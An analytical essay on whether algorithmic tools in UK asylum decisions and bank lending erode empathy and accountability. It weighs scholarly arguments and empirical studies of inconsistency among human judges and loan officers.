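# Does algorithmic decision-making in asylum, lending and other high-stakes areas erode empathy and accountability?

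## How asylum claims and loan applications are decided, and where algorithms enter

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. Governments use it to sort visa and asylum applications, pay out benefits and look for fraud. Banks use it to decide who may borrow and at what price. The software can range from a list of fixed rules to a language model, and it can decide a case or only determine which office handles it. Critics object that it removes the person who could have understood an applicant's situation and answered for the result. Defenders reply that human deciders are inconsistent, biased and hard to check. Both sides make claims about how officials and lenders decide cases, and that work is very different in asylum and in lending.

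### An asylum claim

Refugee status determination is the procedure for deciding whether a person meets the legal definition of a refugee. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The Convention leaves each state to design its own procedure. Britain's is a useful example because the Home Office, the interior ministry that runs it, publishes most of its instructions to staff and has been trying out AI tools on live claims.

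Suppose a woman crosses the Channel in a small boat and claims asylum on the Kent coast. Walsh (2026), in *Q&A*, describes the stages ahead of her. At screening, officials take her fingerprints and photograph and ask who she is, how she travelled and, briefly, why she came. The Home Office can decline to examine her claim if she has a connection to a country it considers safe, though it removed only 38 people to third countries between January 2021 and mid-2025. She then has a substantive interview, usually by video, with the caseworker and interpreter often in another building and her lawyer, if she has found one, typically absent.

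The Home Office's *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025) tells interviewers to keep their arms uncrossed, to smile where appropriate and, on video, to look up from their notes regularly and nod. The advice has a practical purpose, because much of the evidence concerns torture or sexual violence, and a frightened person may never volunteer it. Interviewers must also give applicants a chance to explain anything that looks implausible or inconsistent. Caseworkers can skip the interview if the papers already justify granting the claim, or if the applicant's statements are so contradictory or improbable that the claim is clearly unconvincing.

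The caseworker then assesses credibility by checking whether the claimant's account is detailed and consistent, matches what she told the screening officer, and fits the Home Office's published notes on conditions in her country. These tests are cruder than they look, since trauma damages memory and people fleeing their country rarely carry papers. For that reason, although the burden of proof is on the claimant, the Home Office (2023) requires the caseworker to help investigate. Its guidance on credibility concedes that the caseworker may be better placed than she is to substantiate parts of her story.

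For claims made since June 2022, the caseworker must answer five questions, which the Upper Tribunal (2026), the court above the first level of immigration appeals, restated this August. The caseworker must find it more likely than not that the woman has a characteristic that could lead her to fear persecution, such as her religion, and that she does in fact fear it. A lower standard, "reasonable likelihood", applies to the other three questions, which are whether she would face persecution on return, whether her state would fail to protect her, and whether she could live safely in another part of the country.

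Under the case law that the Upper Tribunal reaffirmed, a caseworker can give some weight to a piece of evidence without finding it probably true, and must weigh all the evidence together rather than prove or discard each fact in turn. The judges also quoted the UN refugee agency's handbook, which includes the examiner's "personal impression of the applicant" in what leads to the decision and calls for "a spirit of justice and understanding".

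If the Home Office refuses, she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the case afresh. In 2025, judges overturned around two in five of the refusals that reached a hearing, according to Walsh. That number is alarming, but it isn't an error rate, because not every refused claimant reaches a hearing and the judge may see evidence that the caseworker never had.

### A loan application

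The lender has a narrower decision to make, which is whether the applicant will repay and what price would make the risk worth taking. Someone applying online for a few thousand pounds, for example, enters her income, her job, her housing costs and the sum she wants. The lender adds a file from a credit agency, a company that pools repayment records from many lenders. The file shows her existing debts and any missed payments.

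A model turns these data into a credit score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay. In logistic regression, a long-established method, the calculation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of repayment, each x is a fact about the applicant (income, say, or the number of missed payments), and each b is a weight that the lender or agency has estimated from past borrowers. The lender usually rescales the result so that a higher score means a safer borrower.

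It then needs a cut-off. Imagine that the lender earns £400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £4,000 on one that she does not. It breaks even where 400p = 4,000(1 − p), which gives p of about 91%, and it turns away anyone below that. If it charges enough to earn £800, the break-even point falls to about 83%, so some of the people it would have refused can now borrow at a higher price. (Real lenders also have to allow for running costs, and for the fact that dearer loans are harder to repay.)

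Setting a cut-off means judging which mistake is worse, and so does setting the standard of proof in asylum law. A lender wants to be nearly sure of repayment because a bad loan costs it far more than a good one earns. British judges settled on a lower standard for the risk of persecution because a mistaken refusal can send a person back to face persecution.

An applicant who scores below the cutoff receives a notice of refusal, which may give a main reason, such as too much existing debt. She can correct a mistake in her credit file, ask the lender to look again, complain to an ombudsman or regulator, or try another bank. These options are her recourse, meaning her practical means of having the decision explained, corrected or reversed. Unlike an asylum seeker, she can't have a judge rehear her case from the beginning, but she can apply to several lenders instead of depending on the Home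 Office alone. Having several lenders to choose from helps her less if they all buy the same credit score.

### What the software takes in and puts out

Rule-based programs take in structured facts and return the result their rules prescribe. The same input gives the same output, and anyone who can read the rules can see why. The weakness of these programs is that somebody has to supply the facts in a form the rules can use. Forster (2022), in *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era*, describes a research group that tried in 1986 to translate British citizenship law into computer code and had difficulty with phrases such as "being of good character". A program can easily store the rule that an applicant must have good character, but it cannot apply the rule until a person or another program has decided whether this applicant does. The phrase "well-founded fear" in asylum law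 poses the same problem more severely.

Statistical models use past cases to produce an estimate, such as a credit score. The German immigration authority uses software that analyses a recording of an asylum seeker's speech to estimate which dialect it matches. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) gives an example result of 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic. Such estimates describe how closely a person resembles others in the data. The speech analysis cannot establish where an asylum seeker grew up, let alone whether her account of persecution is true.

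A language model takes in text, such as an interview transcript along with an instruction, and generates new text one fragment at a time. It can condense a long interview, answer a question about country conditions or draft a letter of refusal. Forster judged in 2022 that no technology could reliably code the legal tests for refugee status, and that still seems right about coding rules. But a language model can now produce text that reads like a reasoned decision without anybody having coded the test. The reasoning may be unsound. The text may include a fluent statement that has no basis in the transcript, or omit a hesitant remark on which the whole claim depends, and a second run may produce a different result.

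Real systems often combine these methods. For example, a language model could extract the facts from a document, a statistical model could score them, and a fixed rule could apply the cut-off. The software's role in the procedure matters more to the applicant than which methods it uses.

| Job | In an asylum claim | In a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising | Sorts claims by urgency or complexity | Sends unusual applications to a human underwriter |
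| Summarising | Condenses an interview or a set of country reports | Reduces bank statements to income and spending totals |
| Scoring | Estimates the likelihood of a dialect or a false document | Estimates the likelihood of repayment |
| Recommending | Proposes questions, or a grant or refusal | Proposes approval, refusal or a price |
| Deciding | Issues the outcome with no official involved | Approves or refuses online within seconds |

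Governments have so far mostly used algorithms in the ways listed in the upper rows of the table. Ozkul (2023) surveyed European practice in *Automating Immigration and Asylum* and found a Dutch tool that searches for similar asylum applications, Italian software that transcribes interviews, and five countries that extract data from asylum seekers' phones to check their identities and stories. Uses like those in the bottom row appeared in decisions about visas, residence permits and citizenship, but not refugee status. Such uses are ordinary in lending, and the EU's data protection law gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a standard example of an automated decision.

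### Why "automated or not" is a matter of degree

A solely automated decision is one that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. Having a human in the loop may not meet this standard, because the term covers any arrangement in which a person must act before the machine's output takes effect, even if that person only clicks "confirm" hundreds of times a day. One sign of real review is the override, when a reviewer departs from the machine's output. A constant risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

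Palmiotto argues that the distinction between automated and human decisions leaves out most of what happens in migration offices, and proposes classifying software by how officials use its output. In her survey, only favourable decisions are solely automated. Norway, for example, automatically grants some family residence permits and citizenship applications and passes the rest to a caseworker. She classifies all other uses of software as triage, suspicion or evidence.

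Triage determines who handles a case and how. The British scheme for resident EU citizens received more than seven million applications after Brexit, and software matched them to caseworkers by complexity. Automated suspicion marks a person for investigation. A Home Office tool flags possible sham marriages, and flagged couples have faced interviews, home visits and delays of up to seventy days before they could marry. The tool made no legal decision about these couples, but its output led officials to investigate them. Automated evidence goes into the file to help prove a fact, as the German dialect report does.

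The categories overlap. A caseworker who later considers a residence application can still see the marriage tool's rating, so a flag can become evidence. The categories let Palmiotto apply old legal rules without first settling whether a decision was "automated". Under those rules, suspicion must be reasonable and individual, whether a person or software raised it, and people must be able to see and contest the evidence against them, even if software generated it.

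The taxonomy leaves out how much weight the output carries. A caseworker might ignore a dialect report or refuse the claim because of it. Ozkul notes that such a report cannot by itself be a ground for refusal, but warns that officials may still rely on it too heavily. A scale from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which Forster reports, partly fills this gap by distinguishing between decisions that take effect automatically, decisions in which the analysis narrows an official's choice, and decisions that it merely informs. Lending shows why this second measure is necessary, since two banks can buy the same score and use it differently. One may refuse every applicant below a cutoff, while the other considers the score alongside the rest of the file. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it treated the score itself as an automated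 decision because it played a "determining role" in the bank's refusal.

### Four disputes in one

Someone who complains that algorithms erode empathy and accountability may mean that decisions have got worse, that applicants no longer get a hearing, that officials have stopped caring, or that nobody answers for mistakes. Any of these can happen without the others. Norway's automatic grants involve no hearing and no official who cares about the applicant, but the successful applicants presumably don't mind. A kind and attentive caseworker can still get the country information wrong.

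Judging whether decisions get worse requires a way to tell which ones were correct, and lenders have more evidence of this than the Home Office does. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, though not whether the people it refused would have. The Home Office gets no such feedback about the people it returns. Appeal results can serve as a substitute, but they have the faults already mentioned. Consistency is easier to measure, but it doesn't show that a program's decisions are correct.

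Being heard is a matter of procedure. It means that the applicant can give her account to someone, respond to doubts about it, and have her response considered. This can provide evidence, since often only she knows the explanation for a discrepancy. Many people would say that being heard also has value even when it doesn't change the decision.

Caring involves empathy, which can be cognitive (understanding another person's situation from her point of view) or affective (sharing her feeling). An interviewer needs cognitive empathy to see why a survivor of torture might muddle dates, and could have it while feeling very little. The nods and uncrossed arms described in the Home Office's instructions show good manners, but they are not evidence of either kind of empathy. Empathy can affect a decision only where the official has discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes in an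 individual case. A caseworker has no right to refuse someone she finds to be a refugee, but two careful caseworkers could read the same transcript and lawfully disagree about whether to believe it. A bank clerk who may not depart from the cut-off has no discretion, so her sympathy will not get anyone a loan.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or ombudsman. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These may include a fine, a ruined reputation, or the forum blocking or amending the decision. The consequences only have to be possible. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, so publishing a scoring model's source code would not be enough.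 A specific person or body must also be able to demand an explanation and judge it.

On this account, the actor can be an organisation as well as a person. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a system causes harm but no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible, perhaps because no one could have foreseen or controlled the error. Even then, a ministry or a bank can have to answer for the harm.

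A person can also get recourse without anyone being held accountable. Suppose a language model's summary left out the one sentence in the woman's interview that explained why she had changed her account, and the caseworker relied on the summary and refused her claim. A judge who hears her in person may believe her and allow the appeal. The Home Office would have lost the case, but nobody would have had to explain the summary.

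## The case that automation removes someone who can listen and answer

People who object to automation are often thinking of an encounter like the one between that judge and the woman in front of her. Melwani, writing for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation about the British asylum system, describes a man who stumbles through his memories in an interview room before a machine turns them into a few neat paragraphs. A human clerk can also reduce a person's life to a short summary. Lawyers, philosophers and a pope have given four different accounts of what is lost when software does the work.

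### A claim about one person

Kinchin (2024), in *The Human in the Feedback Loop*, examines predictive analytics, meaning software that forecasts the outcome of a claim from past cases. Governments have hardly used it to decide refugee claims, but researchers have built plenty of it. In one American project, Chen and Eagel trained a model on more than 500,000 asylum decisions from a 32-year period and predicted the outcome correctly 82% of the time. Kinchin's case against letting such models guide decisions runs roughly like this:

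1. Whether a woman is a refugee depends on what she fears and on what could happen to her if she returned.
2. A predictive model compares her with earlier claimants through features they share, such as nationality, religion or family size.
3. Those features do not add up to the legal definition of a refugee, singly or in combination.
4. So an official who relies on the prediction risks applying a different test from the one in the Refugee Convention.

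The American model illustrates her concern. Its inputs included the judge's gender, the year the judge graduated from law school, and the weather. Those inputs made sense for Chen and Eagel, who were looking for bias, but nobody could defend the weather as a ground for refusing asylum. The model's 82% accuracy measures how well it predicts judges' decisions, not how well it identifies refugees. Kinchin found that none of the studies she reviewed explicitly took its features from the Convention's criteria. Assessing the applicant's credibility is most of the purpose of an asylum interview, but one research team explained that a model meant to anticipate decisions can't include credibility, because the judge establishes it only while deciding the case.

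Kinchin also thinks the models reason in the wrong way, if they reason at all. Supervised machine learning, the usual method, is inductive. It derives general patterns from past cases whose outcomes are known. Refugee decisions are abductive, which means the decision-maker looks for the best explanation of incomplete evidence. Suppose the woman gives two different dates for the same arrest. She may be lying, but it's also possible that trauma muddled her memory, the interpreter made a mistake, or she converted the date incorrectly from another calendar. The caseworker has to think of these possibilities, ask about them and compare the answers. Kinchin draws here on the refugee-law scholar Hilary Evans Cameron. Evans Cameron would also have the caseworker consider whether more evidence is available and how serious a mistake would be, and prefer the claimant's explanation unless another is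 decisively stronger.

A model learns from what happened to other people, but a claimant can have a well-founded fear of something that has never happened to her, such as a threat that a militia has yet to carry out. Past outcomes also combine two findings, that a claimant was afraid and that she had good reason to be, so earlier claimants' states of mind can affect a new claimant's result. Models do worst on unusual claims because the data include few like them. After a mass arrival such as that of Syrians in 2016, the data contain thousands of similar cases and perhaps a handful about a feud that threatens one family in an otherwise peaceful region.

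Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), by Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen, argues that the standard of proof is a problem for current models, which can estimate risks across a large set of data, such as a financial portfolio, but do much worse at determining whether one individual faces a risk that is real but low. Suppose a tribunal treated a one-in-ten chance of persecution as enough to meet the standard. An insurer with ten thousand policies can rely on estimates that are right on average, but a caseworker needs to know whether one claimant's risk is 5% or 15%. A model can't learn the difference, because there is no feedback on what happens to claimants who are returned. Training on past decisions doesn't solve this, because they vary too much with the decision-maker to serve as a standard of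 correctness.

But caseworkers routinely compare people with groups. A caseworker who reads that the police in some country beat members of a religious minority, and therefore believes a claimant from that minority, has reasoned from the group to the individual. Kinchin accepts that findings of persecution in similar cases can help show that a fear is objectively justified. Her reply has to be that a human caseworker can start from the comparison and abandon it when the claimant says something that doesn't fit.

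This reply works well for software that takes in a dozen fixed features. It is weaker for a language model, which takes in the whole transcript and can list several explanations for the two dates if asked. Kinchin answers that generative AI still finds correlations and does not reason in the legal sense. That may be true, but a caseworker wants to know whether the output is reliable, and calling it correlation doesn't tell her. The Verfassungsblog piece gives a better reason for caution, which is that developers have generally built language models that risk inventing an answer when they should express doubt. That is a serious defect in a field where so much depends on doubt, but researchers are trying to fix it, so this part of the argument may not last.

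Another part of the argument depends on a disputed reading of the law. Some scholars deny that a refugee has to feel afraid, and Kinchin quotes a Canadian judgment that the refugee definition was surely not designed to exclude "brave or simply stupid persons". In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?* (2022), Kinchin and Mougouei proposed removing subjective fear from the test. If courts agreed, a model's inability to gauge a claimant's state of mind would matter less, but the shortage of data about unusual claims would remain.

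Predictive tools might help refugee claimants if the law required officials to resolve doubt in the claimant's favour. Radio Free's *Could artificial intelligence improve decision-making in refugee cases?* (2021) suggests that, under the right legal rules, AI could lead to fewer refugees being sent home to persecution. According to the article, Canadian law instead makes claimants prove each of their assertions, so a tool that revealed how uncertain everything was would hurt them.

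The argument that each person must be judged on the particulars of her case is much weaker in lending. A bank with thousands of borrowers can do very well with estimates that are right on average. An applicant who would have repaid may reasonably feel wronged by a refusal, but the bank never agreed to judge her on anything except her odds of repaying.

### A judge who could be judged

Kinchin's argument concerns what software can't do, and it gets weaker as software improves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, wanted a defence of human judgement that would hold even against a machine that outperformed every judge. The usual defence is that people catch disastrous mistakes that machines miss, and they expected it to wear thin. Theirs is about equality:

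1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial, go to prison or otherwise suffer the effects of its decisions.
3. So some judgements should stay with people, even if machines would make them better.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, and they say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A human juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God", because she could be on trial herself one day. They think this possibility makes a verdict an act of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another rather than simply submit to an authority above them.

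Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges should be open to judgement, but thinks this requirement serves further ends, which a society might secure by other means if machines did the judging. One of these ends is presumably restraint, since a judge who could be tried under the same law has a reason to keep it bearable. If citizens could inspect an AI judge's rules and vote to change them, they might get the same restraint without needing a judge who could be tried.

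Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that being open to judgement is part of treating the defendant as an equal, so it isn't a tool that could be swapped for a better one. Their restatement, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), calls this a "deontic" reason, meaning one about what people owe each other whatever the results. But the paper also defends role reversal on the ground that it makes mercy easier, and mercy looks a lot like one of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's further ends.

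The argument faces a bigger difficulty when it is extended from juries to asylum. A British-born caseworker will almost certainly never apply for asylum in Britain. The applicant cannot vote there, so it is hard to describe her refusal as self-rule. A defender could say that the caseworker could also suffer persecution somewhere, and that may matter, but this is a weaker connection than democratic equality. Lending has the opposite problem. A loan officer may well be refused a mortgage by another bank, but neither bank exercises democratic authority over anyone. The argument therefore supports keeping juries, and perhaps judges, much more strongly than it supports keeping human caseworkers or underwriters.

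### Mercy and dignity

In his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, the pope chose the same examples as this debate. Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, wrote that AI systems could come to determine whether an applicant for a mortgage is reliable and whether someone receives political asylum. Part of his concern was practical, since an error in one system can repeat itself across many cases. The rest was about what a person is, and it can be put as an argument:

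1. A person is more than the data about her, and she can change and leave her past behind.
2. An algorithm sorts people by data, most of it about their past.
3. Respect for her dignity requires that others leave room for compassion, mercy and forgiveness.
4. So nobody should let an algorithm's classification stand as the final judgement on her.

In the same message, Francis welcomes the prospect of AI freeing people from drudgery, and he does not ask governments and banks to give up algorithms. On this view, someone could be content with an automated refusal and still have been treated as data rather than as a person. The argument therefore does not depend on whether applicants feel heard by a machine, which researchers have tested in experiments.

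His successor, Leo XIV, signed an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Brockhaus (2026), in *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical*, reports that Leo called on developers and society at large to adopt "shared standards of social justice", and denied that AI is a morally neutral tool. Francis had already rejected the idea that technology is neutral and said that producers, users and governments should all have clear legal responsibility for systems that manipulate or control people. Both popes therefore ask for much more than a compassionate official at the end of the process.

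Forgiveness doesn't always need an official, though. British credit agencies delete a default from a borrower's file after six years, and a program can apply that rule without any feeling for the borrower. A lender could write other lenient rules, such as ignoring payments missed during a serious illness. If mercy means giving people a second chance, software can give one to everyone who qualifies. An official with discretion may show mercy mostly to people who remind him of himself. The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further and argues against a general right to a human decision.

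Henderson and Brennan-Marquez hold that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. The natural defense is that a borrower who qualifies under a lenient rule is only getting what the rule gives her, whereas mercy requires someone who could lawfully insist on the harsher result to decide against it. That seems to be what the word means, but it also means that mercy covers little of this dispute. A refugee isn't asking for mercy, because the Convention entitles her to protection. Mercy matters more when someone falls just outside the definition and asks to stay on compassionate grounds, or when a borrower has missed three payments and asks the bank to wait. If an automated system can't refer such requests to a person with discretion, these people lose a real chance of mercy.

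### Nobody to answer

Francis also warned that automation could conceal who is responsible for a decision. Philosophers of technology had worried about this for decades. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done with computers. A recent asylum case helps to explain them. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, an automated system changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's testimony, and the authorities then denied her claim.

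Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability the problem of many hands. Engineers wrote the translation software, a company sold it, an agency bought it and an official trusted it, so each contributed to the mistake but none caused it alone. Another barrier is that people treat bugs as a fact of nature for which no programmer is to blame. People also use the computer as a scapegoat. The official says that the system got it wrong, and everyone stops asking who was responsible. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where a software company keeps all its property rights in a product but disclaims responsibility for what the product does.

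Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), made a more radical claim about machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
2. A learning system's behaviour comes partly from its data and experience, in ways that its makers and users cannot fully predict or control.
3. So when such a system does harm, there may be no one whom it is fair to hold responsible.

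Matthias concluded that society must either do without these machines or accept a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility can't close.

Hannah Arendt described a similar problem in human institutions. In *On Violence* (1970), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it the worst kind of tyranny, because its subjects have no one they can even ask to answer for what it does. Her account supports the critics but also suggests an objection to them. If people working with paper files could already produce rule by nobody, software isn't what removed the answerable person. An applicant whose file has passed through six departments may find it just as hard to reach that person as an applicant assessed by software.

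A problem with Matthias's argument is that a minister who buys a system nobody can predict has made a choice whose risks she could foresee. Similarly, the law holds the owner of a dangerous dog responsible even if he couldn't have known which child it would bite. The minister's department can also still be accountable in Bovens's sense.

The critics can reply that an organisation's answer is often poor. It may pay compensation without finding out what went wrong, or may be unable to find out because the supplier won't disclose how the product works. The Lowy Institute points out that when private companies design these systems, a state can blame the limits of technology for an error that its own policy caused. The purchased system then becomes the scapegoat Nissenbaum described. She did not think the barriers to accountability she identified were permanent, and recommended standards of care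 for people who write software and strict liability for those who sell it, so that sellers would pay for harm without anyone having to prove a fault. Her argument is stronger than Matthias's because it describes how people avoid answering for a decision, and does not depend on there being no one who could answer.

### Fixed rules and learning systems

Only Matthias's argument requires a learning system, and even then it doesn't apply to every statistical model. A lender can read the weights in a logistic regression and work out any applicant's credit score with a calculator. A large language model has billions of weights, and its developer can't predict which sentence it will drop from a summary. The responsibility gap he describes is much more plausible for the language model.

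Nissenbaum's barriers apply to even the simplest software. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine with faulty programming that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. It did not use machine learning. Arendt's point applies even when no computer is involved. The arguments about role reversal and mercy apply equally to a list of if–then rules and to a neural network, since neither can stand trial or take pity on anyone.

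Only part of the concern that automated systems overlook individual circumstances depends on machine learning. Kinchin's objections about training data apply only to systems that learn from past decisions. But a fixed rule also sorts people by the features its author thought of and ignores everything else about them. A statute does this too, but an official or judge usually prevents absurd results by noticing when a case is one the drafters never imagined. If a government has a program apply the statute and gives nobody the job of noticing such cases, it loses that protection, however simple the program is.

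### Applicants who cannot go elsewhere

All four arguments apply to rich and poor alike, but refugee-rights groups are more concerned with how little power asylum seekers have. Unlike a borrower, who can try another lender, someone who has claimed asylum in Britain can't take her case elsewhere. She may not speak English and could be sent back to a country where people want to kill her. This makes it hard for her to refuse a new tool or complain about it.

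Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports criticism of British plans to give caseworkers AI summaries of interviews and country information. Laura Smith of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, wanted the government to spend the money on well-trained decision-makers who could be held accountable. Martha Dark, who founded the campaign group Foxglove, said a human in the loop offers limited protection if that person is working from a faulty summary. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, objected that people relive their trauma in these interviews only for the authorities to reduce it to a summary. She also said governments try out digital tools on migrants without proper accountability, and that the tools may then spread to welfare and debt recovery.

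Some of these objections are to the Home Office more than to software. The Refugee Council, which supports refugees in Britain, told Context that earlier attempts to speed up decisions had led to poor refusals, more appeals and a longer queue in the courts. Those attempts would have had the same effects with or without a language model. A good deal also depends on who has the tool and what they want from it. The Verfassungsblog piece describes some tools that work in the claimant's favour. Australian researchers have used generative AI to help asylum seekers understand their rights and lodge complaints, and similar software could help lawyers find comparable cases or spot translation errors.

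Secrecy about the use of AI is harder to excuse. The European Student Think Tank's *Automating Asylum* (2026) describes scholars' concern that language analysis, credibility scoring and similar tools may influence decisions while applicants struggle to understand or contest them. The barrister Susie Alegre told Context that lawyers challenging a refusal will need to know what part AI played in it. If a claimant and her lawyer don't know that a language model summarized her interview, they have no reason to ask for the summary or check it against the transcript.

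## The case that algorithms can be fairer and easier to check than people

An asylum claimant can't check a caseworker's thinking any more than she can check a summary she never learns about. His refusal letter gives reasons, but nobody can tell whether those reasons persuaded him or whether he disliked her manner and found them afterwards. Defenders of algorithms start from this comparison. They need only show that software judges asylum claims or loans better than the people who do it now, or that it is easier to correct.

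### Which judge hears the case

The best evidence that human deciders are inconsistent comes from the United States, where immigration courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed decisions from all four levels of the American asylum system, including about 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Grant rates could differ because claimants vary by city and nationality, so they compared judges in the same courthouse deciding claims from people of a single country.

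Grant rates still differed enormously between judges. Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. In Los Angeles, one judge granted asylum to 9% of 117 Chinese applicants, while a colleague granted it to 81% of 118.

Some of this could in principle be reasonable disagreement. But if each claim has one right answer and the two Los Angeles judges received similar claims, they would have disagreed on at least 72 of every 100, and one of them would have been wrong each time. Their error rates would therefore add up to at least 72%, so at least one judge would have been wrong in 36% of cases or more. These figures don't show which judge that was. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge who grants far more claims than her peers may be the one deciding fairly.

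Their count of outliers is less convincing. They treated an officer as an outlier if her grant rate was more than 50% above or below her office's average. One office granted only 15% of Chinese claims, so any officer below 7.5% or above 22.5% counted as an outlier, and 31 of 52 did. The count included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases. An officer who decided exactly 25, by the same standard as everyone else, would fall outside that range about a quarter of the time by chance. Chance doesn't explain the officer in the same office who decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none.

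More recent figures show a similar spread. TRAC (2025), a research organisation at Syracuse University, found that judges' grant rates in San Francisco ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% over the six years to August 2025. Those rates cover all nationalities, so they are a rougher comparison than the Los Angeles figures.

Dawn's *US asylum approval rate falls to lowest in a decade* reports that judges nationally granted 48.1% of the asylum claims they granted or denied in the 2023 fiscal year, and 8.8% in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. If every judge refuses almost everyone, the gaps between judges will shrink and the courts will become more consistent, but it would be strange to call that fairer. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, argues in Business Standard's *US asylum rates plunge to 7% under Trump, 'activist' judges replaced* (2026) that a wide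 spread of grant rates is a sign of independent judging, and that the government has unfairly skewed the courts by firing judges.

WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, in his response to *Refugee Roulette*, warned against drastic cures for inconsistency. His caution seems right about firing judges or imposing quotas. But independence is valuable because it lets a judge follow the evidence, and it's hard to believe that the evidence about Colombians differed so much between two courtrooms in the same building.

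### The case before this one

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) examined whether a judge's decision in one asylum case influences the decision in the next, unrelated case. Nobody could defend such an influence, whereas a judge who refuses nearly everyone may at least have a reason. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens itself out quickly, so that a coin that has just come up heads is due for tails. A judge who thinks this way and has just granted asylum may expect the next claim to be weak before hearing it.

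The asylum data covered 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. The researchers compared judges' decisions after a grant with those after a denial, adjusting for each judge's usual leniency, recent decisions in the same court, and the applicant's nationality and legal representation. Over the whole sample, a grant made the next grant only 0.5 percentage points less likely. The effect rose to 3.3 points when they excluded judges who nearly always ruled the same way on a given type of claim and compared only consecutive cases of the same type on the same day. After two grants in a row, the next applicant's chance of asylum was 5.5 points lower than after two denials.

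To estimate how many decisions this changed, Chen and colleagues double the effect and multiply it by the share of claims granted and the share refused. In the narrower sample, the result is 1.6% of decisions. For the whole sample, where judges granted 29% of claims, the same formula gives 2 × 0.005 × 0.29 × 0.71, or about one decision in 500. The effect is small compared with the difference between two judges in Miami, but it would matter a good deal to the person whose claim came after two grants.

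Loan officers showed a much larger effect, at least in an experiment. Experienced officers from Indian banks each assessed six real, previously processed loan applications in random order. Some earned 20 rupees per approval, whether or not the loan was good. In that group, approving one loan made an officer 8 percentage points less likely to approve the next, and 23 points less likely if the officer had a moderate approval rate. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect among officers with moderate rates fell to about 5 points.

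The officers knew that no real loan depended on their answers, so the effect in a working bank is probably smaller than 23 points. Better incentives reduced the bias, and more experienced judges showed less of it, so employers have ways to reduce it besides replacing people with software. Still, a logistic regression gives an applicant the same score whoever came before her. If a language model works through several files in one session, the earlier files could affect her score.

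### Whom empathy favours

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a bad guide to helping them. He compares this kind of empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to feel it for those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves. He cites an experiment by C. Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants who first imagined how a sick girl felt were more likely to move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

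An asylum caseworker may warm to a claimant who reminds him of his sister and weeps when he expects her to, and feel nothing for the next one, who describes in a flat voice how she was tortured. In *Refugee Roulette*, applicants who brought one dependant won 48.2% of the time, against 42.3% for those who came alone. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that judges may sympathise more with people who have a family to protect, though they also think such applicants may seem more credible. In lending, an applicant's likability is even less relevant, and a manager's sympathy for some customers looks a lot like favouritism.

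One could object that Bloom attacks the wrong kind of empathy, because interviewers need the cognitive kind, the ability to understand other people's minds. Bloom would largely agree, since he thinks this ability is useful, though morally neutral because con men and torturers depend on it too. His argument is therefore a reason to stop interviewers' feelings from deciding cases, not to get rid of interviewers.

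I think this reply succeeds, but defenders of algorithms still have a point, because cognitive empathy is probably also easier with people like oneself. A British graduate can easily imagine why a student activist deleted her messages, but may find it harder to see why a farmer can't name the month of his arrest. Software has no sympathies of its own, but a model trained on the decisions of sympathetic officials will reflect whom they sympathised with.

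### What an inspector can open

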